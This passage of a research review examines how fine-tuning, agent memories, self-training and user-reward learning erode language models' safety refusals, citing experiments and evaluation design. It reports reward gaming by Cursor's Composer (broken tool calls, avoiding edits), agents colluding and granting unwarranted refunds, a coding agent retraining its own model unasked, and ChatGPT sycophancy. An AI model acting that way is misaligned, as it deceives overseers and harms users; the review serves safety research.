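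The order of the tasks made a large difference. Trained on the same 15,000 examples, Llama ended at 19.6% when the order was science, then summaries, then code, and at 52.1% when it was summaries, then code, then science. Randomness in training is too small to explain this difference. When the researchers ran one order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama.

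Training on science questions raised harmful compliance on both models, wherever the questions came in the sequence. On Llama, they added 4.6 points as the first task but 21.7 points after summaries and code. A developer who tested the science data on Llama as released would have seen the small effect and could have concluded that the data was fairly safe.

Harmful compliance didn't rise at every step. Fine-tuning Mistral on code lowered it every time code followed another task, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%. Some of the smaller falls may be noise (the drop from 75.0% to 73.8% is three requests out of 240), but the 15-point fall is 36 requests. A fall like that could help erosion go unnoticed, because a developer who compared the 57.9% version only with the one before it would have recorded a big improvement in safety, even though the model was less safe than at release.

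In both models, the first update raised the rate more than the next two combined. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's rate went from 5.8% to 23.2%, then 29.7%, then 33.5%. Mistral's went from 52.1% to 64.3%, then 70.8%, then 68.7%. Multiplying the first update's increase by three would therefore greatly overestimate the total. With only three updates, it's hard to say whether the rate was levelling off.

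These steps were also large. Llama's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 30.4% after its first update on code, a change that testing before and after would have revealed. The experiment is good evidence that losses from several ordinary updates don't simply cancel out, but it doesn't show erosion in steps too small to notice.

The updates also reduced needless refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested harmless requests that look dangerous, using a difficult set from the OR-Bench benchmark. Llama refused 72.4% of them at release and, on average, 12.3% after the three updates. Mistral's rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. Training seems to have made the models more willing to answer any request that looked risky, whether or not it was harmful. A product team that mostly heard complaints about needless refusals would have been pleased with the new versions.

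Harmful compliance can also rise when the successive tasks are alike. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained the models on each part in turn, it rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Those runs also allow a rough, unplanned comparison with training in a single update. In the main experiment, one update on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of training steps, raised the rate by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. When the training was split into three updates, the rate rose much more on Mistral and by almost the same amount on Llama. I wouldn't call this a test of the slippery-slope effect, because the examples didn't become more severe, each part had its own adapter and learning schedule, and the split sequence ran only once per model.

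### New learning overwrites old

The simplest explanation for the loss of refusals is catastrophic forgetting. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training changes weights in a few directions, which mainly affect how a model processes unsafe inputs. If fine-tuning on harmless examples damages these changes, the model's score on the new task hardly drops, so the training does little to correct the damage.

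A little calculus shows when damage is likely. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss, which is the direction in the space of weights where that loss rises fastest. One training step moves the weights by −ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If r is the gradient of the loss on requests that the model should refuse, and H is the curvature of that loss, then the step changes the refusal loss by about

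−η (g · r) + ½ η² gᵀHg.

The first term depends on the directions in which the task and the refusals pull the weights. The new task strengthens refusals if the directions are similar and weakens them if they are opposite. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and pointed away from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on these raised harmful compliance above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

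The second term is a reason to expect that training on even unrelated tasks will weaken refusals. After thorough safety training, the refusal loss should be near a minimum, where r is close to zero and the loss curves upward. A step in almost any direction therefore makes refusals slightly worse.

This also affects whether losses add up. Random changes in the harmful compliance rate would mostly cancel. But if the weights move in random directions away from a minimum, their squared distance from it grows in proportion to the number of updates, and so does the expected refusal loss. Refusals could then erode even if the updates had no direction in common. This calculation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped minimum and small movements. It fits Mistral less well, since a model that complied with half of the requests at release was probably not near such a minimum, which may be why some updates lowered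 its rate.

There is some direct evidence that changing a model's weights can remove its refusals even when the change teaches it nothing. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a certain level of noise, the model's refusals disappeared, while its usefulness declined only slowly.

The minimum may have a flat floor and a sharp edge rather than the shape of a bowl. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Peng and colleagues, who described such a "safety basin". Small random changes to the weights inside the basin leave refusals intact, but safety collapses once the weights cross the edge. If so, a long series of small updates could look harmless in every test until one of them took the model over the edge. The final rates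 of 20% to 52% on Llama don't look like one sudden collapse of all refusals, but different kinds of request might have edges in different places.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like that, a refusal is the most natural way to continue.

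The researchers tested this on two versions of Llama-2. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they made it start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they supplied the safety-trained version with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

Fine-tuning could break such a refusal quite easily. The new examples teach the model to start with a summary or a line of code, which makes it less likely to open with "I cannot". Without that opening, the rest of the answer is close to what the model would have written before its safety training.

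To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to only 3.2%. After training on database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. The models learned the new tasks almost as well with the penalty as without it.

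This shows where the loss appears, but I think it is weaker evidence about the cause. A refusal nearly always shows in the opening words, so protecting those words should help no matter what weakened the refusal. The cause may simply be overwriting that does its damage there.

### A pull back toward pretrained behaviour

Before safety training, a model learns from a huge amount of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that further training lets the model spring back toward what it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that when new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger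 than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text.

The proof assumes that the model has trained on the pretraining text, the safety data and the new data together, which seems to me especially doubtful here because ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. Ji and colleagues also report experiments in which models' performance fell quickly at first, then more slowly as the models returned to their pretrained behaviour. This effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The fast early drop resembles the large first losses on Llama and Mistral.

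Bach and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained version. They sorted the Dolly examples by gradient size and fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples at a time. The examples with the largest gradients increased harmful compliance the most. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on these, compared with 12.7% after random examples and 5.8% after examples with middling gradients. They then compared each model's outputs with those of its pretrained version using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was 0.14 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.18 after middling ones, so the more harmful training left the model closer to its pretrained version.

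The gap is small. The researchers also checked whether the largest gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights. They found correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer of two models and none in the middle layers. They call this preliminary support, which seems a fair description.

### What separates the explanations

Elasticity does not easily explain why the content of the training data matters so much. If the pull toward pretrained behaviour depended only on the amount of data, 100 carefully chosen harmless examples should do about as much damage as 100 random ones, but the chosen examples did far more. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between whole datasets, with Llama-2 complying with 16% of harmful requests after training on 14,400 examples from Dolly and with none after 15,000 from ORCA. Elasticity also fits poorly with the updates that lowered Mistral's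 compliance rate.

Overwriting explains these results better, because its effect depends on how the new task's gradients relate to those of refusals. It also explains the order effects, since both gradients change as the weights move. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado largely prevented the loss by mixing reminders of the model's earlier behaviour into the training data, as one would expect if the problem is forgetting. But this explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. To test it properly, a developer would have to measure the gradients before an update and predict which refusals will weaken.

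The form of the answers may matter more than their subject. In the experiment by Bach and colleagues, the large-gradient examples mostly had harmless subjects. Many were classification or short factual questions, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the group with middling gradients. A model that normally writes at length has to change a lot to answer so briefly. This fits both overwriting and the dependence on opening words, because such a short answer leaves no room for a preamble.

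The three explanations can all be partly true. For example, new training could overwrite the weights behind the opening words, and the model would then fall back on pretrained habits. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety depends on a sparse set of weights and that the similarity between new data and the original safety data matters. I don't think anyone can yet say how much each contributes.

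### Careful settings prevent much of the loss

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that others attribute to fine-tuning itself. A high learning rate makes each step large, and a small batch (few examples per step) makes the direction of each step erratic. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that high learning rates and small batches led to larger safety losses. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate, then leveled off.

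Kim's team searched for better settings while training on Dolly, and extended the training where slower learning required it. They tested direct harmful requests as well as jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past refusals. They also scored the models on harmless prompts, where higher is better:

| Model | Direct requests, ordinary → tuned settings | Jailbreak prompts, ordinary → tuned settings | Score on harmless prompts, ordinary → tuned settings |
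| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Tuning prevented most harmful compliance with direct requests on Llama-2 and Qwen, but less on Phi-3. It helped much less with jailbreak prompts, although some of those probably worked before fine-tuning. It also made the models somewhat worse on harmless prompts.

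This is a serious objection to treating the results on sequences of updates as general. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same settings throughout, including a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 in 2023. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights, but gentler settings might well have produced smaller losses in safety.

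Bach and colleagues used half that learning rate and a single pass through each task, but harmful compliance still rose sharply. They trained each of three models on general instructions, then maths, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. Averaged over the versions after each update, harmful compliance was 36.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 44.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2% to 3% before training. Limiting the size of the gradients in each step, a common way to stabilise training, lowered Qwen's figure only to 31.2%.

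Better settings may make erosion harder to detect. A developer would notice a jump to 16%, but could miss a rise to 4.6% or dismiss it as noise. Kim and colleagues tested only single updates, so we don't know whether increases of that size would accumulate over fifty updates.

Results vary between models, which is another reason to be cautious about general claims. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2 from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma-1.1-7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%. This may be partly because they trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama's learning rate. But Gemma-2 also lost much less than Llama-3 in the three-task experiment, where the learning rate was the same. In the four-task experiment, Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%, well below the other two models. Nobody has shown which features of a model's original training account for these differences.

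### Small models, few updates and single requests

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, all of these are open models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The results from these small models don't show whether larger ones would keep their refusals better or worse. Larger models might do better because they have more room to learn a new task without disturbing old behaviour, but they might do worse if elasticity does grow with size.

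These experiments also used only three or four updates, which were large and taught distinct tasks. A deployed assistant might receive several small updates a day, adding up to hundreds, all based on similar work. Its developer would probably include some safety training as well. The experiments show what happens when nobody protects the refusals, so they don't predict what would happen at a careful company.

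These measurements have limitations. Kim's team counted a response to a direct request as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a useless answer could count as harmful compliance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used automated judges without having people check the judges' errors. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Changes of two or three points in a single run therefore mean little, but the largest rises far exceed the variation Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured between random seeds.

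The tests also consisted of single requests for text, so they didn't measure whether a model would misuse a tool or give in after a user had pushed back several times, as in the CodeBot example. The models learned from answers written by people or other programs, so if one update made a model more willing to answer a dangerous question, its new answers did not become training data for the next. The experiments therefore could not detect erosion that reinforces itself.

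## What happens when agents learn from their own experience

When a system learns from its own work, each update affects the data it learns from next, so an update that weakens its refusals can lead later updates to weaken them further. Researchers have begun to test such systems, which they often call self-evolving agents, but few experiments track whether a system keeps refusing the same requests over many updates.

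### Training on tasks the model writes itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest record of a gradual decline. They used Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for writing tasks it can learn from. The reward depends only on the coding tasks, and nobody supplies harmful examples.

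The researchers ran this procedure for 200 training steps on two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one general and one for coding. Every 10 steps they gave the model harmful requests from HarmBench and recorded the share of safe responses. That share fell over the course of the run. (They plotted smoothed curves, which show a trend well but could hide a sudden drop.)

Many small changes can therefore add up in one direction without any harmful data. This result is weaker evidence about commitments that a developer has built in and tested, because the general version was a base model, which had not yet had the usual training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A training step is also much smaller than an update, since all 200 steps would count as one update if a developer released only the final version.

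Shao and colleagues also compared finished systems with the models they started from. Self-training made a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct less safe, even though that model had already learned to refuse. Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on increasingly difficult tasks. Before this practice it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. SEAgent fits the definition of erosion better because it had once refused, but it was measured only twice, so it's unclear whether it stopped refusing gradually or all at once.

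An agent may even start the retraining itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes a coding agent that fine-tuned its own underlying model without being told to. The paper also reports that such retraining can remove a learned refusal.

### Memories of finished work

Refusals can also become less frequent while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then made 160 requests for malicious code, first without the stored memories and then with them in the model's input. With the memories, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the harmful compliance rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

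Out of 160 requests, refusals fell from 159 to 87, while harmful compliance rose from 1 to 33. The remaining 40 answers were neither refusals nor harmful compliance. The grading scale has intermediate scores for irrelevant code and for malware that only partly works, so many of the lost refusals probably became poor attempts. A stronger coding model might have produced working malware in more of these cases.

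The comparison shows that a model with unchanged weights can lose nearly half of its refusals when its input changes, but it doesn't isolate the memories as the cause. Before the learning, the standing instructions were one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards they contained the memories and also told the model, several times, to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the task. Those added sentences might weaken refusals even with an empty memory. The wording mattered, because refusals rose to 66.9% when the researchers presented the memories as reference material only and told the model to decide for itself.

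The researchers did not run a control with neutral text of the same length. They tested the agent only after the third round, so the result can't show whether the loss grew from round to round.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing control. The agents did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored what had worked, and retrieved the three most relevant items at each step of a new task. When the researchers then tested the agents on harmful tasks, this experience raised harmful compliance in all seven models on all three test sets, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

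For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra descriptive instructions of equal length. The harmful compliance rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, were:

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
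| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone explains little of the increase. The control is imperfect, because extra instructions differ from memories in form as well as content. But adding memories of refusals had the opposite effect, which also suggests that the content matters. Those memories led to more needless refusals, however.

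Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the memories an agent accumulates from harmless tasks. An agent that books flights and tidies kitchens has no reason to refuse, so its memory fills with examples of how to complete tasks. When a harmful request resembles one of those tasks, the agent retrieves a working procedure but nothing about when to stop. For example, an agent asked to start a fire might retrieve its note on lighting a stove.

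The researchers checked this by reading cases in which retrieved memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory had supplied either a generic procedure or an action that was dangerous in the new setting. But in 18% to 39% of the cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the main cause was that the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, so an action that previously failed now worked. These cases should not count as erosion, because the agent had already been willing to take the unsafe action and had only lacked the ability.

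### How the loss grows with experience

Zhao and colleagues measured harmful compliance every 20 steps in the runs where the memory kept growing. It rose sharply at the start, then levelled off and never returned to its original level, which looks more like a single early loss of safety than gradual erosion.

The retrieval limit is a likely reason. The store of memories can grow indefinitely, but the agent reads only three at a time. After the first few tasks, its input contains as much experience as it ever will, and a larger store can only make those three memories more relevant. When the researchers let GPT-4o retrieve more memories, its behaviour became less safe. A cap on retrieval may therefore limit erosion, but it can't stop it entirely, because the researchers report that safety kept declining in longer runs of up to 800 steps.

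A single bad experience can also matter more than the number of experiences. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with one model playing the agent and others playing the customers who rated it. The agent's behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to offer refunds whatever the customer had asked. Each measurement used only ten test questions, so every changed answer moved the measured rate by 10 points, but the logs make it plausible that the highly rated refund led to the collapse.

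The raters in such simulations can be very artificial. One prompt published by Shao and colleagues describes a customer who gives a high score only if the sales representative lies about the product. In another experiment, they wrote the agents' memories of past experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models then often chose the action with the best record of success even when it was plainly wrong, such as suggesting deep breathing to someone who had been shot. None of the models did this without the memories. These cases show how strongly misleading memories can influence a model, but not how often real work would produce them.

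*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost earlier skills when new memories pushed out useful ones or competed with them. The experiments didn't measure safety, but an agent could presumably lose a record of a well-judged refusal in the same way.

### Changes to the software around the model

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if its weights and memory don't change. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the steps an agent followed to solve coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best version generated three answers independently and had the model combine or choose among them. This version refused 5.6% of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 36.3% of the same requests before the changes.

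Selection alone could produce a fall of about this size. If each of three attempts has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system returns a refusal only when all three are refusals, the expected refusal rate is 0.363³, or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the step that chose the most detailed answer tended to discard refusals, and an engineer reading the workflow would have seen only a standard way to improve accuracy.

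Agents also failed in an experiment on tools they wrote themselves. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless purpose in the first task and could reuse it in the second, where a security flaw would matter. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. This is a serious problem, but the experiment doesn't measure erosion because it had no earlier version of the agent that handled the same situation safely.

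Safety losses can also be temporary. *DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten generations in which each accepted change to the program became the starting point for the next. Without monitoring or a way to undo changes, 47.41% of the runs accepted a harmful update and 30.39% became less safe at some point, but only 7.76% were less safe at the end. About three-quarters of the runs that got worse had therefore recovered by the tenth generation. Developers couldn't rely on such recoveries, though, because users would have been exposed to the unsafe versions in the meantime.

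### When breaking a rule pays

Most of the experience in these studies came from tasks where good behaviour and reward went together. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in situations where departing from their trained behaviour brought more reward. The agents' weights stayed fixed during the test, so the agents learned only from a record of earlier choices and rewards in their input.

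In the first experiment, a model could solve maths problems with a Python tool or by reasoning alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool deducted 0.7 units, and reasoning alone deducted 0.2. The researchers had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately. After five rounds of experience on mostly easy problems, the version trained with reinforcement learning used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

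Avoiding the tool was sensible on the easy problems. A model that can solve one either way nets 1.0 units without the tool and only 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using despite the extra 0.5 deduction if it improves the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The model had carried a habit from the easy problems over to the hard ones. However, the researchers' published example pairs a hard problem with a stated reward of 1.2, and with that reward the tool would have to improve the chance by about 42 points. If they used the same wording throughout, skipping the tool was more reasonable than the result suggests.

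The second experiment tested how violations spread. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The researchers had trained some of the agents not to collude. When four colluders were enough for collusion to succeed, this training lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate climbed again once agents saw collusion succeed. In one run, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

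Experience could also strengthen the trained behaviour. When collusion needed six or eight participants, the first attempts usually failed and the collusion rate fell, often to nearly zero by the last round. The size of the reward mattered less than whether earlier attempts had succeeded. This suggests that early failures could protect a commitment, for example if an agent's first attempts to export restricted files fail.

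The experiment was less alarming than the word "collusion" suggests. In the published prompts, each agent had $1 million and could invest it in a shared pool. Success benefited every agent, including those who kept their money, and nobody outside the group lost anything. The feedback described success as successful cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that a visible record of rewards can override a trained preference within two rounds, but that preference was a recently learned reluctance to join a harmless investment, and a refusal to write malware might be much more stable.

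In a third experiment, eight agents bargained over quantities such as a city's limit on night-time noise. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push the figure in the direction its role required. Violations by GPT-4.1-mini became more common over six rounds, but a Qwen model trained to keep to its role rarely violated it in any round, so the training held up in this experiment. Some of the counted violations may simply be compromises, such as a bar owner accepting a lower noise limit.

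### Learning from users at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. For each new version, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current one, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues compared groups of users and found that this training made Composer's edits stay in the codebase 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

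Composer learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, the reward depended partly on Composer's edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming much rarer and changed the reward.

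The clarifying questions show how small updates can come to push in the same direction. According to Cursor, the reward never reached a point where it favoured editing again. Refusals could erode in the same way if complying always scored slightly better. But the direction of drift depends on what the reward leaves out, and Composer drifted toward doing less, the opposite of what harmless memories did to the agents in Zhao's experiments.

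Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of gaming harder to hide, because they want working code and complain when they don't get it. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls but not for harmful requests that end with a satisfied user, as the CodeBot example showed.

OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to ChatGPT also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, but the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

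The sycophancy was clear two days after the release finished. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

Neither case is a measured loss of refusals. Cursor published no refusal rates, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows whether refusals changed.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Cursor trains almost entirely on outputs from the model version it is updating, which researchers call on-policy training. There is good evidence that this preserves old abilities better than the supervised fine-tuning used in most of the experiments on ordinary updates. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning improved the model's scores on the new task and hardly changed its scores on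 older ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with a greater loss of earlier ability.

Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward answers that someone else wrote, which may be very unlike its own. Reinforcement learning instead reweights the model's own answers. Let π₀(y | x) be the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and let p be the total probability of all correct answers. The closest model that always answers correctly has

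π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / p for every correct y, and 0 for every other y.

If a model learns to always answer correctly but keeps the original model's relative preferences among correct answers, its KL divergence from the original is −log p, where p is the original's success rate. That is 0.69 if the original succeeded half of the time and 2.3 if it succeeded one time in ten. Training on supervised answers can move the model much further, even when those answers are equally correct.

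Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A simple curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language model. When the researchers trained the classifier on supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from staying close to the original model, whatever the training method.

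The older tasks covered knowledge, common sense, coding and similar abilities, and none involved refusing anything. A model can keep these abilities even when it stops refusing requests, as the experiment with random noise in Llama-2's weights showed.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, did measure safety. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code. On average over five sets of harmful prompts, reinforcement learning changed the harmful compliance rate by −3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25 points. The average conceals a difference between models, which the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, brings out:

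| Starting model | Training | Harmful compliance before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% |
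| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% |

The improvement comes from a maths model that complied with most harmful requests before training. The other four reinforcement learning runs ended slightly worse, and the largest rise, 5.8 points, was in the model that started out safest. Some of the smaller rises may be noise, and the 32-billion-parameter model hardly changed on the four smaller prompt sets. Reinforcement learning still harmed safety far less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the supervised models learned from different data, which may explain part of the difference.

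Cho and colleagues also derive when reinforcement learning should leave safety alone. Let s be the chance that a type of answer is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty changes the average safety on a given prompt by

Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β).

The covariance measures whether safer answers tend to get higher or lower rewards. An answer to a request for malware can't get a reward for correct maths, so w is the same for every such answer and the change is zero. But the derivation treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on maths can still affect its answers about malware. That may be why the 32-billion-parameter model became less safe on the largest prompt set, and why safety fell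 under Absolute-Zero, which also uses reinforcement learning on the model's own automatically checked answers.

A reward based on user approval breaks the condition. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for malware, and users approve of 20% of refusals and 80% of compliant responses. With β = 1, the formula gives a refusal rate of 83% after one update. If each later update starts from the previous version and measures its penalty from that version, the rate falls to 73% after two updates and 31% after five. If every update instead measures the penalty from the version tested before release, the rate stays at 83%.

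## Choosing the commitments to test and how to score them

Before a developer can measure erosion, it has to write down what the system must refuse, avoid or report, precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether the system complied. Company policies are rarely that precise. A rule such as "Do not give medical advice" doesn't specify when it applies or how much of a partly medical question the system may answer.

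### From a policy to test cases

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits each rule for a company chatbot into a trigger (when the rule applies), a scope (the part of the response it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). For example, "be honest about fees" becomes "whenever a customer asks what it costs to leave, the amount in the reply must match the customer's contract." Each test case has a short list of what the response must include and what it must leave out. The grader, usually another language model, checks the response against this list, so it doesn't have to interpret the policy each time.

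Some test cases should involve several rules at once. In one study, people labelled 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots. Of these, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and those went wrong about three times as often as the others. In a controlled test of five models, error rates were 2% to 4% when each rule came up alone and 16% to 49% when the same rules came up together. The researchers wrote the combined requests to provoke failures, so the second range probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use.

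A badly worded rule can make good behaviour look like a violation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules. One OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice. The graders applied it literally and marked models non-compliant for explaining how to do CPR. If an update taught a model to give CPR instructions, a test built on that wording would count the change as erosion.

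OpenAI has a way to catch such errors early. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the company's policy, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. For each prompt, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them, and checked that the grader's verdicts matched those labels when it was given the note. Any developer could do the same before testing a model.

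OpenAI's set has fewer than three prompts per clause, though, so it gives only what Guo and Wolfe call a low-resolution view. Tracking erosion requires testing fewer commitments with many more cases for each. The best candidates are commitments that guard against serious harm and that the update data might weaken, such as honesty about fees in an agent that learns from whether customers stay. The released version also has to pass most of the cases, because otherwise later failures wouldn't show that the commitment had eroded.

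Listing the chosen commitments beside their tests will show which ones lack a clear test. For example, GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses avoiding destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

### Why one average hides erosion

Suppose a developer tests 20 commitments with 50 harmful requests each, and the system refuses 48 of the 50 requests to falsify a record. Some months later it refuses only 18. That change lowers the overall refusal rate by 3 percentage points, which could be mistaken for noise, and small gains on the other 19 commitments could cancel it out.

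Averages in real evaluations can hide changes like this. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that harmful compliance rose by 8% overall from one generation of GPT models to the next. It rose by 18% on prompts that included images but fell by 4% on text-only prompts, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time overall but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation.

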